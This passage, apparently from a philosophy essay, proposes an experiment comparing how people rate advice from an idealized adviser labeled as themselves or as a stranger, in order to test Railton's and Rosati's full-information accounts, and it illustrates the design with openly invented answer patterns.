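This gives eight combinations. Each participant should see only one of the two labels, because anyone who saw both would probably guess the study's purpose. The recommendation should be the same whichever concern the adviser argues from. Otherwise, a preference for one option could look like a preference for one adviser.

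Right after reading the advice, participants would say how likely they were to follow it, which measures engagement. The next day, when participants were rested, the researchers would explain how they had made the adviser and correct any mistakes in its advice. They would then ask participants whether the mere fact that this adviser wanted something for them counted in favor of it, apart from any information or argument. That question is closer to Rosati's requirement that a person care about her adviser's wishes when she is thinking clearly.

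Here are two invented patterns of answers to the second question, for sound advice, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Adviser's concern | Label | Pattern that favors Rosati | Pattern that weakens her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | You | 60 | 60 |
| Shared | Stranger | 55 | 30 |
| Rejected | You | 20 | 55 |
| Rejected | Stranger | 15 | 25 |

In the pattern that favors Rosati, the adviser's rating falls by 40 points when she has a concern the participant rejected, whether or not she is called "you", and calling her "you" adds only 5 points. People would be responding to what the adviser cares about, and hardly at all to whether she is presented as them. In the other pattern, calling her "you" adds 30 points, and a rejected concern barely lowers the rating of an improved self. That would support Railton's expectation that people respect their own better-informed opinion.

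A further version could use concerns that participants lack but would like to have. Similar ratings for these and for shared concerns would support the view that an adviser can differ from a person without losing authority, as long as the person aspires to be like the adviser in that respect. If the label "you" made people more willing to follow the flawed advice on the first day, but this effect disappeared once they knew how the researchers had made the adviser, the label would have influenced them without giving them a reason they could accept.

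Averages wouldn't be enough, because a full-information account would face a problem if even a few people gave near-zero ratings to every adviser who had a concern they rejected. The researchers should give each participant several decisions of each kind to distinguish a settled attitude from a careless answer. A defender of Railton could still say that these people were not thinking clearly, but he would need evidence other than their indifference.
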